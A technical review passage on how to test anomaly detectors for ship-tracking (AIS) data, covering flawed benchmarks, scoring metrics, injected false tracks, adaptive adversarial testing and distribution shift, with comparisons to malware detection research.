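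In *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026), a detector still gave useful results when 20% to 30% of its reference data were anomalous, though it performed clearly worse. The same paper reports that 122 of 259 files in a widely used Yahoo benchmark contain anomalies in their training data, so even data curated for testing can be contaminated.

Maganaris, Protopapadakis and Doulamis (2024), in *Outlier detection in maritime environments using AIS data and deep recurrent architectures*, trained a network to reproduce 100 days of US coastal tracks and stopped training early so that it would learn the usual patterns and not the odd ones. They flagged a ship's track for a day if the network's error on it was more than six standard deviations above the average. The method found ships that appeared in entirely different places within a day. But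 they had no labels, so they could not measure whether stopping early had worked or what the threshold missed.

Another defence is to clean the training data first. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing how much of the data is bad. It measures how well a network reproduces each example early in training and removes the examples that fall in sparsely populated regions. That should work for scattered errors, but it might keep the false tracks where dozens of tankers have simulated the same voyage, because those tracks may be as dense as the true ones. Checking a sample of the "normal" port calls against satellite images would be slower but safer.

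### What critics of anomaly benchmarks found

These problems also occur outside AIS research. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular data sets for detecting anomalies in any kind of time series and found four faults: many cases were trivial, anomalies were far too common, some labels were wrong, and in some series the anomalies came near the end because machines had run until they failed. In one Yahoo series, only one of two almost identical drops is labelled.

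Wu and Keogh's best-known result is that a single line of code solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series. This slightly overstates how well the code performs, because they used the labels to search for the best settings for each series. The result still shows that a high score on those data did not require a sophisticated detector. They offered a replacement archive of 250 series with one anomaly in each.

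Five years later, good data sets were still scarce. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) cites an overview in which all but four of the available data sets were synthetic. *PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD, a collection of existing data sets whose makers corrected inconsistent labels.

Researchers have also changed how they score detectors. For years they mostly used point adjustment, which credits a detector with a whole anomalous stretch if it flags any one point in it. A detector that flags points at random will therefore get credit for most long stretches. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) found that random scores reached an F1 of 0.89 on artificial data with point adjustment. A 2026 review, *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, strongly advises against the practice but finds no replacement that everyone accepts.

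Hwang and colleagues scored every report separately, without point adjustment. This avoids inflating scores but can be too strict. A coast guard needs one timely alarm about a six-hour deviation, but a detector that raises only one is scored as catching one report and missing five. Reporting the number of events detected, along with false alarms per day, would be closer to what the user needs.

Lyu then tested the newer measures on random detectors. In a single run, a random detector came within 90% of the best real detector on at most 11% of series. But researchers often run a detector several times and report the best run. When Lyu kept the best of about ten random attempts, it scored nearly as well as the best real detector on a quarter of the series under AUROC-type measures. With 41 attempts, that share rose to about 60%. Under measures based on precision and detection rate, such as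 AUPRC, it stayed at 14% or below on that archive.

Each series in that archive has one anomaly, so a detector's AUROC depends on how it ranks one short stretch and varies a lot by chance. Tests on the few tankers whose false AIS tracks satellite images have confirmed have much the same problem, however many reports each track contains. A random detector's AUPRC stays close to the share of anomalous points, so repeated attempts raise it little. Lyu recommends using AUPRC-type measures and either doing a single run or reporting the number of runs.

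### One benchmark or several

Röchner and colleagues think better data and measures are not enough. They wrote a trivial detector that checks only whether a record's values are among the highest or lowest 5% for each feature, and ran it on ADBench, a collection of 57 data sets. It ranked second of five, although it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. They conclude that averaging results over unrelated data sets hides what a detector cannot do. They want tests grouped by scenario, meaning a set of applications that share the same kind of anomaly, data and priorities.

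In one of their examples, adversaries hide anomalies so that each looks normal alone but differs from its close neighbours. They argue that precision should come first in this scenario, because investigating an alarm is expensive. The scenario fits the tankers fairly well. A simulated port call is harder than the case they describe, since its neighbours may be simulated too.

Röchner and colleagues discuss the objection that many small benchmarks would split the field and let each developer pick the one that makes its product look best. They propose fixing the measures for each scenario in advance and continuing to report the common measures as well. This seems workable for AIS because the descriptions of the adversary already divide the cases into sets.

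The drawback is that some sets would be very small. The Black Sea set would have a dozen tankers with the same frozen coordinates, which probably amount to one case. A developer could use that set to check whether a new version has stopped finding them, but not to estimate a detection rate.

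## Testing by injecting false tracks and signals

When there are too few documented cases to estimate a detection rate, testers can create more. In red-team injection, a tester acts as the adversary, adds false records or signals to the detector's input, and counts how many the detector flags.

The main advantage of injection is that the tester knows which records are false and exactly when each falsification starts and ends, without waiting for a satellite to pass overhead. The tester can also run the detector twice on the same genuine voyage, once as recorded and once with a falsification added. Any change in the score comes from the falsification, not from the ship or the weather.

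Testers can also use injection to represent adversaries missing from existing data sets. Cases confirmed by satellite images will rarely include a small tanker that hides its position for one night, but a tester can create a hundred such tracks.

Testers still need genuine tracks, and any unnoticed false voyages among them will distort the measured false-alarm rate, as before. The injected tracks are based on the tester's idea of the adversary, which may be wrong.

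Published tests inject false data into stored records or the sensor picture of a ship system, or broadcast false satellite signals over the air. Injecting data into stored records is the cheapest method and allows the most test cases. Broadcasting signals best reproduces what a ship's receiver encounters, but it is the hardest method to get permission for.

### False records in stored data

The synthetic anomalies that Hwang and colleagues wrote into Australian tracks are injections of this kind. In *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (2024), Rowe, Lipow and colleagues, who work at or with the US Naval Postgraduate School, instead altered stored data to find out whether an adversary could mislead programs that infer a ship's type from its dimensions and movements. Such programs are useful when a ship does not report its type or reports a false one.

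They took one week of US coastal data from December 2021, which gave 15,590 usable tracks, and summarised each track by properties such as average speed and hull shape. They trained nine fairly simple classifiers on these summaries, then shifted the properties in even steps, from zero to each property's full range, and measured F1 at each step.

The effect on accuracy varied widely among the classifiers. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 100% accuracy to 99.7%. Another classifier's accuracy dropped by nearly 90% for extreme shifts in a single property. A few classifiers became more accurate as the data got worse, which Rowe and colleagues regard as the kind of irregularity an adversary could exploit. Overall, they report no major vulnerabilities.

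That conclusion is probably too generous, at least for the random forest. The test data were altered copies of the training data, and the forest seems to have memorised its examples. It was 100% accurate on the unaltered copies, whereas Rowe and colleagues report 83% to 94% when they describe building the ship-type classifier. They also altered the summaries rather than the underlying position reports. They point out that a real adversary would have to change a whole track consistently to shift an average without arousing suspicion, so some of the altered summaries may not match any voyage a ship could make.

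The stepwise design is still worth copying. Injecting falsifications of many sizes shows how the result changes with size, so readers can find the result for the cases they care about, whereas testing one size gives a single number that depends on the size chosen.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, kept more of the real data. The paper is about port defence against uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary craft, and it uses AIS tracks in place of radar tracks. Recorded attacks are scarce and field trials are hazardous, so Reifschneider gave the detector an ordinary vessel's recorded approach up to a chosen distance, followed by a simulated hostile ending.

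The study is more useful here for its treatment of false alarms than for its detection rates, which concern a threat unlike a tanker with a false track. Reifschneider chose the harbour sites before fitting anything, set the alarm thresholds on genuine traffic only, and measured false alarms on traffic withheld from both steps. The false-alarm rate was 4.9% overall but 12.3% for recreational boats. An injection study that reported only its detection rate would hide that difference, which matters because users will switch off a detector that raises too many false alarms.

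### False contacts in a ship's sensor picture

A ship's crew can compare AIS with radar and with what they see. In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested a system that makes the same comparison for people who steer an uncrewed vessel from shore. They built it on AIS, radar and camera recordings that the University of Plymouth's vessel *Bauza* collected off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024.

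The system uses three image-recognition networks, one per sensor, to detect contacts on the displays and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then adjust that confidence based on whether another sensor shows the same contact, whether the positions agree, and whether the size in the AIS message fits the size of the radar echo. Each check adds a fixed amount if the contact passes and subtracts it if the contact fails. The system shows the operator a suspicious contact with a lower score instead of blocking it.

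In their fourth experiment, Walter and colleagues added false AIS and radar contacts to recorded scenes. They ran 100 examples each with one, three and five false contacts, and compared the networks' confidence before the checks with the adjusted confidence. The correct confidence for a false contact is 0, so the average error equals the average confidence the system gave the false contacts.

| False contacts | Average error, without checks | Average error, with checks | Squared error, without checks | Squared error, with checks |
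|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Walter and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in error of up to 100%, but it reaches 100% only with a single false contact. The checks cut the squared error by about 20% with three false contacts and by about 29% with five. A false contact that still gets a confidence of 0.69 would look quite convincing to an operator.

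Walter and colleagues attribute the good result for one contact to the lack of a matching contact on the other sensors. They also say that the system performs better with more contacts because it has more to verify. In their results, performance did improve from three contacts to five, but it got much worse from one to three. This is probably because several false contacts can sometimes seem to confirm one another, but that is a guess, since the published results do not separate the cases in which it happened.

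The system also has to assess real ships correctly. In 300 ordinary scenes, the checks reduced the average error for genuine contacts from 0.38 to 0.25. However, the errors became more spread out, which suggests that the checks penalised some genuine contacts. Walter and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the system would tell an operator to distrust a real ship.

All of this relies on radar and assumes that false radar echoes are hard to produce. It therefore has little bearing on remote analysts, who have no radar and are the people sanctioned tankers mostly try to deceive.

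### Real signals, with permission

Every September, engineers gather at Bleik, a village on the Norwegian island of Andøya, for Jammertest, where the organisers jam and counterfeit satellite-navigation signals outdoors. *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026) calls it the largest open-air exercise of its kind, and several Norwegian public authorities help to coordinate it. The participants know where each transmitter is and what it sends. According to the same paper, most outdoor interference elsewhere is illegal or military, so investigators learn these details only partly or not at all.

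Park and colleagues had exactly this problem in Korea, whereas a Jammertest participant can set an alarm beside a timetable.

*Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation* uses signals that a small Austrian satellite recorded during Jammertest 2025 to study how to locate jammers from orbit. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes an experiment at the 2024 event, in which researchers drove around with receivers on the roof of a car. Jamming substantially degraded one receiver's accuracy, and spoofing made a receiver report a false time and place. The researchers call the degradation unsurprising. They wanted a set of recordings containing both jamming and spoofing that they could share, which Jammertest allows because it places no limits on publishing data.

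*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) has the strongest design of the three for testing a detector. Researchers at Stanford set their detection thresholds using only data they had collected there, so they could not have fitted the detector to the event in Norway where they tested it. The test covered one day of jamming and one day of meaconing, a form of spoofing in which somebody records genuine satellite signals and broadcasts them again. The researchers used the same model of receiver and antenna in both places, so they did not test whether the thresholds suit other equipment.

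None of these experiments evaluated an AIS detector. They concern an earlier step, when a receiver computes its position and may or may not detect that something is wrong. An AIS detector receives only what the transponder sends afterwards. Recordings from Jammertest can show how a receiver behaves under a known attack, but a ship's equipment may smooth, drop or hold on to a bad position before broadcasting it, and a remote AIS receiver may miss the broadcast.

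Legal and safety limits explain why such trials are so rare. Anyone who counterfeits satellite signals outdoors without authorisation creates the illegal interference that a detector is meant to find. ESA points out that ships' fire-safety systems and emergency beacons, as well as power grids, are linked to satellite navigation. In 2025, several UN agencies jointly called for the signals to be protected from harmful interference. Authorised tests can be dangerous too, and a scheduled test probably caused the disruption off Los Angeles in January 2026.

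Broadcasting false AIS signals is risky because an invented tanker would appear on the bridge displays of real ships nearby, whose officers might turn to avoid it. A tester who only needs to know how an analyst's software handles a false track can avoid this danger by adding the track to a private copy of the data.

### When the tester responds to the detector

The tests above use fixed injections, in which testers choose the false cases without using knowledge of how the detector works. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the detector, designs cases to defeat it, sees which ones it catches, and tries again within agreed limits. This measures how well the detector holds up against someone trying to evade it.

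Researchers developed the reasoning behind adaptive tests mainly on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. For years, researchers proposed defences against adversarial examples, and others promptly got around those defences.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend testing a defence within a stated threat model and assuming that the adversary knows everything about how the defence works. They allow the defender to keep a small secret, such as a key, that is easy to replace and that the adversary cannot work out by watching the system. They call tests against adversaries who ignore the defence "of very limited utility".

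One of their examples shows why random testing is a poor substitute. Suppose a system fails on one in a billion random inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so they will almost certainly report a perfect score. An adversary may find the failure by deliberately searching for it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds two rules. The tester should design the attack after the defence is complete, and if the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to start again with knowledge of the new version. The tester should also count the best attack on each case, and not the best attack on average. Write $f(a(x))=1$ if the detector catches false track $x$ in version $a$, and 0 if it misses. Then for $N$ tracks

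$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{a} f(a(x)) \;\le\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} f(a(x))$$

A detector's detection rate against the single most successful version of a false track can be higher than its rate against an adversary who picks a different version for each ship. In an invented example, a detector faces ten ships, each with two possible false tracks. It catches eight of the ten with either version, but misses different ships each time. Its detection rate would usually be reported as 80%. An adversary who chose the better version for each ship would evade detection on four of the ten, so the worst-case rate is 60%.

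By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence was running adaptive tests, but the defences could still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive test. They got around all thirteen and lowered each one's accuracy below the reported figure, in most cases to about the level of a program with no defence. All but one of the teams that had proposed the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

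Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the ones the developers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single attack worked on every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated. Each defence needs a person, or at least a careful effort, which makes the testing labour-intensive.

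The Plymouth study falls short of this standard. In their second experiment, Walter and colleagues used a search program to evolve altered images that raised the confidence of the image-recognition networks. The search adapted to the networks but not to the three checks, which were the defence under test. In the experiment with false AIS and radar contacts, they describe no attacker who adapts to the system. They had strengthened the design after finding that coordinated false contacts could fool a basic version. By the rule in *Obfuscated Gradients*, they needed to test the strengthened version with a new attack designed against it.

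The guidance needs adapting for ships. Most image research limits the adversary to tiny changes, so that the picture still looks the same to a person. A tanker's operator can alter the broadcast as much as they like, but the tanker still has to reach a real terminal and load. Carlini and colleagues describe malware similarly, since the adversary may rewrite a malicious program freely as long as it still works. AIS tests should therefore limit the adversary by what the ship must physically do and whom it must deceive, rather than by how far the false track departs from the true one.

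It is also pessimistic to assume that most tanker operators know the detector fully, since they probably never see an analyst's software. The assumption is more plausible for whoever supplies their spoofing devices. If twelve tankers really did use identical devices in the Black Sea, one well-informed supplier could pass what it learned to all of them at once.

### The nearest thing to an adaptive AIS test

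No published study seems to have run a full adaptive test on a detector that examines ships' tracks. The nearest work is on the Istanbul detector, which checks the transmitter. Abdul Razak and colleagues tested it on recorded transmissions from real ships, treating each ship as if it were claiming another's MMSI, so they did not need to broadcast false signals. Some of the ships' transmitters were already known to the system, and others were new to it.

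At first, each ship claimed a random identity. Abdul Razak and colleagues then let the imagined adversary use inside knowledge of the detector and its stored data to pick the most favourable identity to claim. They scored both versions with the check that compares a transmission with the claimed ship's stored examples, at a threshold where 4.9% of genuine runs triggered false alarms.

| Ship making the false claim | Identity claimed | AUROC | Detection rate |
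|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the system | Random | 0.991 | 98.4% |
| Known to the system | Most favourable | 0.984 | 93.5% |
| Unknown to the system | Random | 0.989 | 97.9% |
| Unknown to the system | Most favourable | 0.944 | 58.0% |

One informed choice by the adversary cut detection of unknown ships from 98% to 58%. The lower rate varied across five trainings of the same detector, with a standard deviation of almost 16 percentage points. The AUROC fell only from 0.989 to 0.944, so on its own it would understate the loss in detection.

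The detector's other check tests whether the transmitter belongs to any known ship. It does not use the claimed identity, so the adversary's choice of identity does not change its detection rate of 88.8% at 5.3% false alarms. Abdul Razak and colleagues therefore recommend running both checks, but they did not measure the combination. If either check can raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate would be between about 5% and 10%, depending on how often the two checks' false alarms coincide.

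The adversary adapted only by choosing an identity once, and changed nothing about the transmission. Abdul Razak and colleagues note that other researchers have imitated transmitters well enough to fool similar systems. Each test stream in the Abdul Razak study also came from a single transmitter, whereas a ship and an impostor may both be broadcasting under the same identity number.

An adaptive test of any detector that updates itself should cover the updating as well as the alarms. Abdul Razak and colleagues reset the alarm threshold using early traffic from known ships, because the old threshold produced false alarms on about 21% of genuine runs ten days later. The reset assumes that this early traffic is genuine. They did not measure the effect of false traffic in that period, but they expect that it would raise the threshold and let more false claims through.

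### Are injected cases realistic?

Injected cases reflect the imagination of whoever writes them, and a poor imagination can bias a test in either direction.

Some injections are probably too easy. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (2026) uses ship tracks altered to waver from side to side by 0.0015 degrees, about 170 metres of latitude, a size chosen to produce "moderate yet detectable" deviations. Because the researchers chose a detectable size, the test shows little about how often the detector would catch real deviations. They also varied the kind of deviation, including some near submarine cables, but that doesn't fix the problem if they chose the strength of every deviation in the same way.

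A tester can also make injections too hard. The most favourable identity in the Istanbul test required access that a tanker's operator is unlikely to have. Someone who judged the detector only by the 58% figure might discard a system that would catch most real impostors.

Because the tester invents the injected tracks, a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one. If a detector misses a track that a real ship could produce, it has a weakness, even if nobody knows how many operators will find it. If it catches every injected track, the tester may only have failed to think of the ones that would evade it. An overall detection rate on injected cases is the weakest evidence, because it depends on the mix of tracks the tester chose.

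Documented cases can help testers keep false tracks realistic, because they show how long such tracks last, which ports they name, and how far the false positions lie from the true ones. A tester could use the displacement patterns that Winkel and colleagues found as templates for regional interference. Winkel and colleagues describe their conclusions as hypotheses, however, so a template may copy a data fault. Investigators have also documented only the cases they caught, so a sensible tester would use those cases to set a starting range and then go beyond it in steps, as Rowe and colleagues did, while keeping the ship's speed and cargo stops physically possible.

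Replaying real events keeps even more detail, because the gaps, delays and neighbouring traffic in the data are real. Reifschneider replayed real data for the genuine part of each track. A tester could also replay the false part from the record of a confirmed episode, such as the weeks when the *Skipper* falsely reported positions off Guyana. Replay helps keep unrealistic invented tracks out of a test, but it can't represent a tactic that nobody has recorded.

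ESA reports that the Swiss company onocoy simulated and collected spoofed navigation data to train a program that separates false signals from real ones. This is a reasonable way to get training data, but the test cases should not come from the same simulator. If they do, the program may learn to recognise the simulator and score well for that reason.

Independent testing is the best safeguard against developers' wishful thinking. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have spent months building a defence easily come to believe in it, and urge them to then try as hard as they can to break it. As the thirteen defences show, developers often fail at this even when they sincerely try. Walter and colleagues chose the false contacts used to test their own system, and the 170-metre deviations also come from researchers testing their own method. At Jammertest, by contrast, developers do not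 choose the signals their detectors will face.

However, an outsider who is good at breaking software doesn't necessarily know more about ships, and may invent a voyage that no terminal, charterer or crew would allow, then report a weakness that doesn't matter. People who track these tankers for a living could help by reviewing the injected voyages before the test, without seeing the detector's scores.

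## Testing on later dates, other seas and new tactics

Testers usually inject false tracks into traffic from the same months and waters as the detector's training data, but users will run the detector on later traffic, often in other waters. In a distribution-shift test, the tester builds the detector under one set of conditions, fixes all its settings, and scores it under another.

AIS detectors need a separate test for each of four changes, because a detector can work well under one and fail under another. The examples below are illustrative.

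| What changes | Build on | Score on |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Red Sea traffic from 2024 | Red Sea traffic from 2026 |
| Region or data source | Danish shore receivers | A satellite feed of the Gulf of Mexico |
| Tactic | Circles and frozen positions | Simulated port calls |
| Response to the detector | Records from before its release | Records from after its release |

A tester can imitate a change of time, region or tactic by holding back part of the existing records from training, but those records do not include spoofers' responses to a detector that is not yet in use.

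### Why random splits inflate scores

Many developers instead shuffle their records and set aside a random share for testing. That gives a fair estimate of performance if the records are independent and future records will resemble past ones, but AIS records meet neither condition. As in the Rostock study, a random split puts nearly identical records from one voyage in both the training and test sets, so a detector can score well by recognising a voyage from its training data.

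Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, measured this effect for models that predict a ship's next few hours. Some anomaly detectors rely on such models and treat a large prediction error as a warning sign. The data covered a month of Danish traffic and a month of traffic around Houston and Galveston. Under a random split, at least 97% of the test ships also appeared in the training data. TrAISformer, a widely used model, then had a one-hour error 23% lower on the Danish data and 27% lower on the US data than when all of a ship's records stayed on one side. (These errors are relative to a simple forecast of constant speed and course, because some test sets are harder than others.)

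The gap grew to 67% and 62% in the largest version of the model, which was hardly any better at predicting unfamiliar ships. Its extra capacity had mostly gone into memorising particular ships.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the detector is claimed to do. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had accept that a ferry operator or a traffic centre watching a familiar fleet can legitimately use those ships' histories. A detector meant to catch tankers absent from its training data cannot rely on such histories.

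Testers should put all the ships affected by one event in either the training data or the test data. The reported positions of almost 200 ships jumped in the Gulf of Mexico on 31 December 2024. If 140 of those ships are in the training data, finding the other 60 mostly tests whether the detector has learned the details of that incident, even though no ship appears in both sets. The same applies to the dozen Black Sea tankers that shared frozen coordinates.

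A random split also mixes later records into the training data, so the detector learns from data its user would not yet have. Using the test period to choose the alarm threshold has a similar effect. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting computer break-ins, classifies this as data snooping.

### Malware detectors tested in date order

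Malware researchers encountered the problem of testing detectors on later data earlier, because their adversaries also change. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) re-ran two well-known Android malware detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. When the apps were shuffled so that training and test sets mixed dates, the detectors reached F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

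Malware comes in families of near-copies. A random split puts at least one member of almost every family into the training data, but in real use, new families keep appearing that the detector was not trained on.

Testing with an unrealistically high share of malicious cases can hide this decay. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, the date-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96, compared with 0.98 and 0.97 with shuffling. A benchmark in which most tracks are false could hide the same weakness in an AIS detector.

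A test can also mislead if its false and genuine cases come from different sources. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained five detectors on genuine apps from one group of app markets and malware from another. F1 was between 0.81 and 0.94 on test data collected the same way. When they reversed the sources in the test data, every score fell below 0.09, because the detectors had learned to tell the markets apart. If false AIS tracks come from a satellite feed and genuine ones from shore stations, a detector could likewise learn to tell the two sources apart.

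A detector can also score well on a single date-ordered split by luck. On one of Chow and colleagues' data sets, a detector called MalScan scored 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. They recommend repeating the test with several cut-off dates and reporting the average and spread of the scores.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tracked the decay over a longer period, training detectors on apps from 2013 and testing them on apps up to 2025. The results below are for one of the better detectors, which used the contents of each app's files.

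| Test years | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The AUROC fell much less than the F1, so the detector could still rank apps fairly well after its yes-or-no decisions had become poor. Labelling 400 chosen apps a month and retraining on them raised F1 to 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in the later years, a large improvement that didn't stop the decline. The extended version of the 2018 study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also reports that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining.

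Test data should also record when each label became available. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. AIS labels can also arrive late. In December 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned the tankers with false calls at Khor al Zubair, months after the calls. A test that uses those labels to train a detector for the summer of 2025 gives the detector information that no user had then.

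How much malware detectors worsen over time is a poor guide to how much AIS models will. In the Danish and US data, splitting the records by date instead of by ship changed TrAISformer's error by only 1% to 5%. But each data set covered a single month, so Raisi and Nazarzehi Had call this a weak test of change over time.

### Istanbul, ten days later

The Istanbul study is the clearest test of an AIS detector on later data. Its detector recognises a transmitter by its hardware. Abdul Razak and colleagues trained a neural network to tell 35 ships apart using signals recorded on 16–18 September 2026. They then fixed the settings and tested the detector on signals recorded on 28–29 September from the same 35 ships and 32 others that were not in the training data.

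For each new transmission, the detector works out $\hat p_t$, the share of a separate set of genuine transmissions that lie even farther from the stored examples. A small share means the transmission is unusual. The running total of the evidence is:

$$g_t=\max\left(0,\; g_{t-1}+\log\frac{0.095}{\hat p_t}\right)$$

The total falls by 1.66 if half of the genuine transmissions lie farther away, and rises by 1.56 if only 2% do. It cannot go below zero, and the detector raises an alarm if the total reaches the threshold within 50 transmissions.

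If nothing has changed since the first recording, a genuine ship's evidence should average about −1.35 per transmission. Abdul Razak and colleagues measured about −0.74 ten days later. The running total therefore fell only about half as fast as intended, so chance variation pushed it over the threshold more often. A threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms in the first session gave 20.9% in the later one.

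The AUROC of the same five trained networks fell only from 0.967 in the first session to 0.956 ten days later, and the difference was not consistent across the networks. A tester who reported only AUROC would have missed that the false-alarm rate had quadrupled.

The random split again gave too high a score. Its AUROC was 0.986, but 91% of its test transmissions came within a minute of a training transmission from the same ship. Leaving at least half an hour between training and test transmissions from the same ship lowered the AUROC to 0.962. The comparison is rough because the tests involved different ships and networks.

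Abdul Razak and colleagues then reset the threshold using the first quarter of the known ships' new transmissions, which took 4.7 hours to collect. They chose the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of runs raised an alarm, weighting every ship equally. On the remaining traffic, the false-alarm rate was 5.3% and the detection rate 88.8%. The false-alarm rate ranged from 3.0% to 9.2% across the five networks, so an operator who trains only one may get a rate above or below 5%. With the reset thresholds, the median alarm on an unknown ship came after about 16 transmissions, or half a minute to three minutes for a ship under way.

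The network's input included the ship's position, speed and course, so it might have learned routes instead of hardware. To check, Abdul Razak and colleagues retrained it on the end of each transmission, which contains none of these, and on an equally short piece that contains position and course. The AUROC was 0.873 for the end and 0.891 for the other piece. Message content therefore explains little of the result, although the shorter input made both versions perform worse than the original.

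Abdul Razak and colleagues used data from one receiver at one site over 13 days, so their study did not test other antennas, other seas or a change of season. Each known ship supplied only 4 to 36 test runs, too few to measure low false-alarm rates well. Detection fell to about 64% at a 1% false-alarm rate, which amounted to about five false alarms. They took each ship's identity from the MMSI in its own message and did not check for duplicated numbers.

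### Refreshing a threshold when the data may be false

The refresh is practical because it requires no examples of attacks. But the Istanbul system recognises genuine traffic only by the MMSI each ship claims, so an impostor who is already transmitting would raise the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose 4 of 100 ships in the refresh data are impostors and all their runs score very high. The rule allows 5% of runs to raise an alarm, and the impostors' runs account for four of those five percentage points. The false-alarm rate on genuine ships then falls to about 1%. At Istanbul, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would have cut detection from about 85% to 64%, with thresholds set using the test data. The operator would see fewer alarms and might mistake this for an improvement.

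Removing suspicious runs with the old detector first would leave only runs that score below the old threshold. The new threshold could then be no higher than the old one, so the extra false alarms would remain.

The refresh therefore needs evidence from outside the detector. Abdul Razak and colleagues suggest using ships whose identity someone has confirmed by sight or through a port authority, or refreshing again on later traffic and comparing the thresholds. Checking by sight is feasible in a narrow strait, but a remote analyst has only occasional satellite images. The ships that are easiest to confirm may also differ from the rest. If they are mostly large tankers, for example, the new threshold may be wrong for small ships.

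The right data for refreshing a detector also depend on what it is meant to find. Ships near Port Sudan have broadcast displaced positions for more than a year. Refreshing an interference detector on that traffic would train it to treat the displacement as normal. A detector of sanctions evasion should probably be refreshed on it, because those ships are innocent and should not be flagged.

### Other seas and other feeds

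Raisi and Nazarzehi Had also split the Danish area along a line of longitude, trained models on one side and tested them on the other. TrAISformer's one-hour error rose from 2.2 km to 15 km, about five times the error of a forecast that assumes constant speed and course. In the US data it rose from 2.2 km to nearly 25 km, about seven times the error of the same simple forecast.

The likely reason is that TrAISformer receives a ship's position as a numbered cell on a fixed map, so it can learn what ships do in particular places. When Raisi and Nazarzehi Had gave it positions relative to the ship's last report, its errors in unfamiliar waters were only about 1.2 times those of the simple forecast. That version was less accurate for new ships in familiar Danish waters, though, so knowledge of places helps only in the waters where the detector was trained.

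Part of the remaining error came from a different mix of ships. In a separate test, leaving tankers out of the training data raised the error on tankers by only 4% to 7%, while leaving out ferries roughly tripled TrAISformer's error on ferries. The tanker result is encouraging for detectors trained on cargo ships and used on tankers, since the two follow similar lanes.

A model can have a higher error in new waters without having failed. *EnvShip* (2026) describes moving forecasting models from Danish to US waters without retraining. The best model's average error rose from 87.0 to 101.5 metres, but the error of dead reckoning, a simple forecast from the ship's last known movement, also rose, from 91.6 to 106.5 metres. The model was about 5% better than dead reckoning in both places, so the US waters were harder to predict. A tester should therefore also run a simple rule on both data sets.

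These studies concern prediction, so applying their results to anomaly detection is an inference. A detector that treats prediction error as suspicious will raise false alarms on honest ships if its model fails in unfamiliar waters. GeoTrackNet, the detector trained off Brittany, also sorts positions into fixed cells, so it would probably need retraining for each new sea area.

Rules based on physical limits should generalize better, because a tanker cannot exceed 60 knots anywhere. The rerun by Raymaker and colleagues on public feeds supports this for a new data source, but their worldwide data end in February 2025. Running the program with unchanged settings on traffic near Hormuz from March 2026 would also test it on a later period and a much larger event.

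No published study seems to hold out a sea area or a tactic when testing an AIS anomaly detector, although the literature is scattered and one may exist. The Istanbul study holds out a time period. Among studies of satellite-navigation receivers, the Stanford team came closest to testing on another region when it set its thresholds in California and tested them in Norway. Awareness of the problem is recent. A 2025 review by Xie and colleagues, cited by Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, covered AIS models of the same general type as TrAISformer and found no discussion of leakage between ships, periods or regions.

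### New tactics

A detector can pass a test on later data and still fail on a new kind of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows this for programs that look for attacks in network traffic. The table gives the share of attacks that each of three detectors caught.

| Detector | Known attacks, random split | Known attacks, later data | Attack types left out of training |
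|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.5% | 76% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 99.8% | 40% |
| Neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 26% |

The later data contained the same types of attack as the training data, which explains why the change of date harmed performance so little. The random forest also caught 99.8% of known attacks after a program had altered them slightly to evade it, but it missed about a quarter of the attacks of an unfamiliar type. Testing a detector on slightly altered versions of known false tracks is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on a new tactic.

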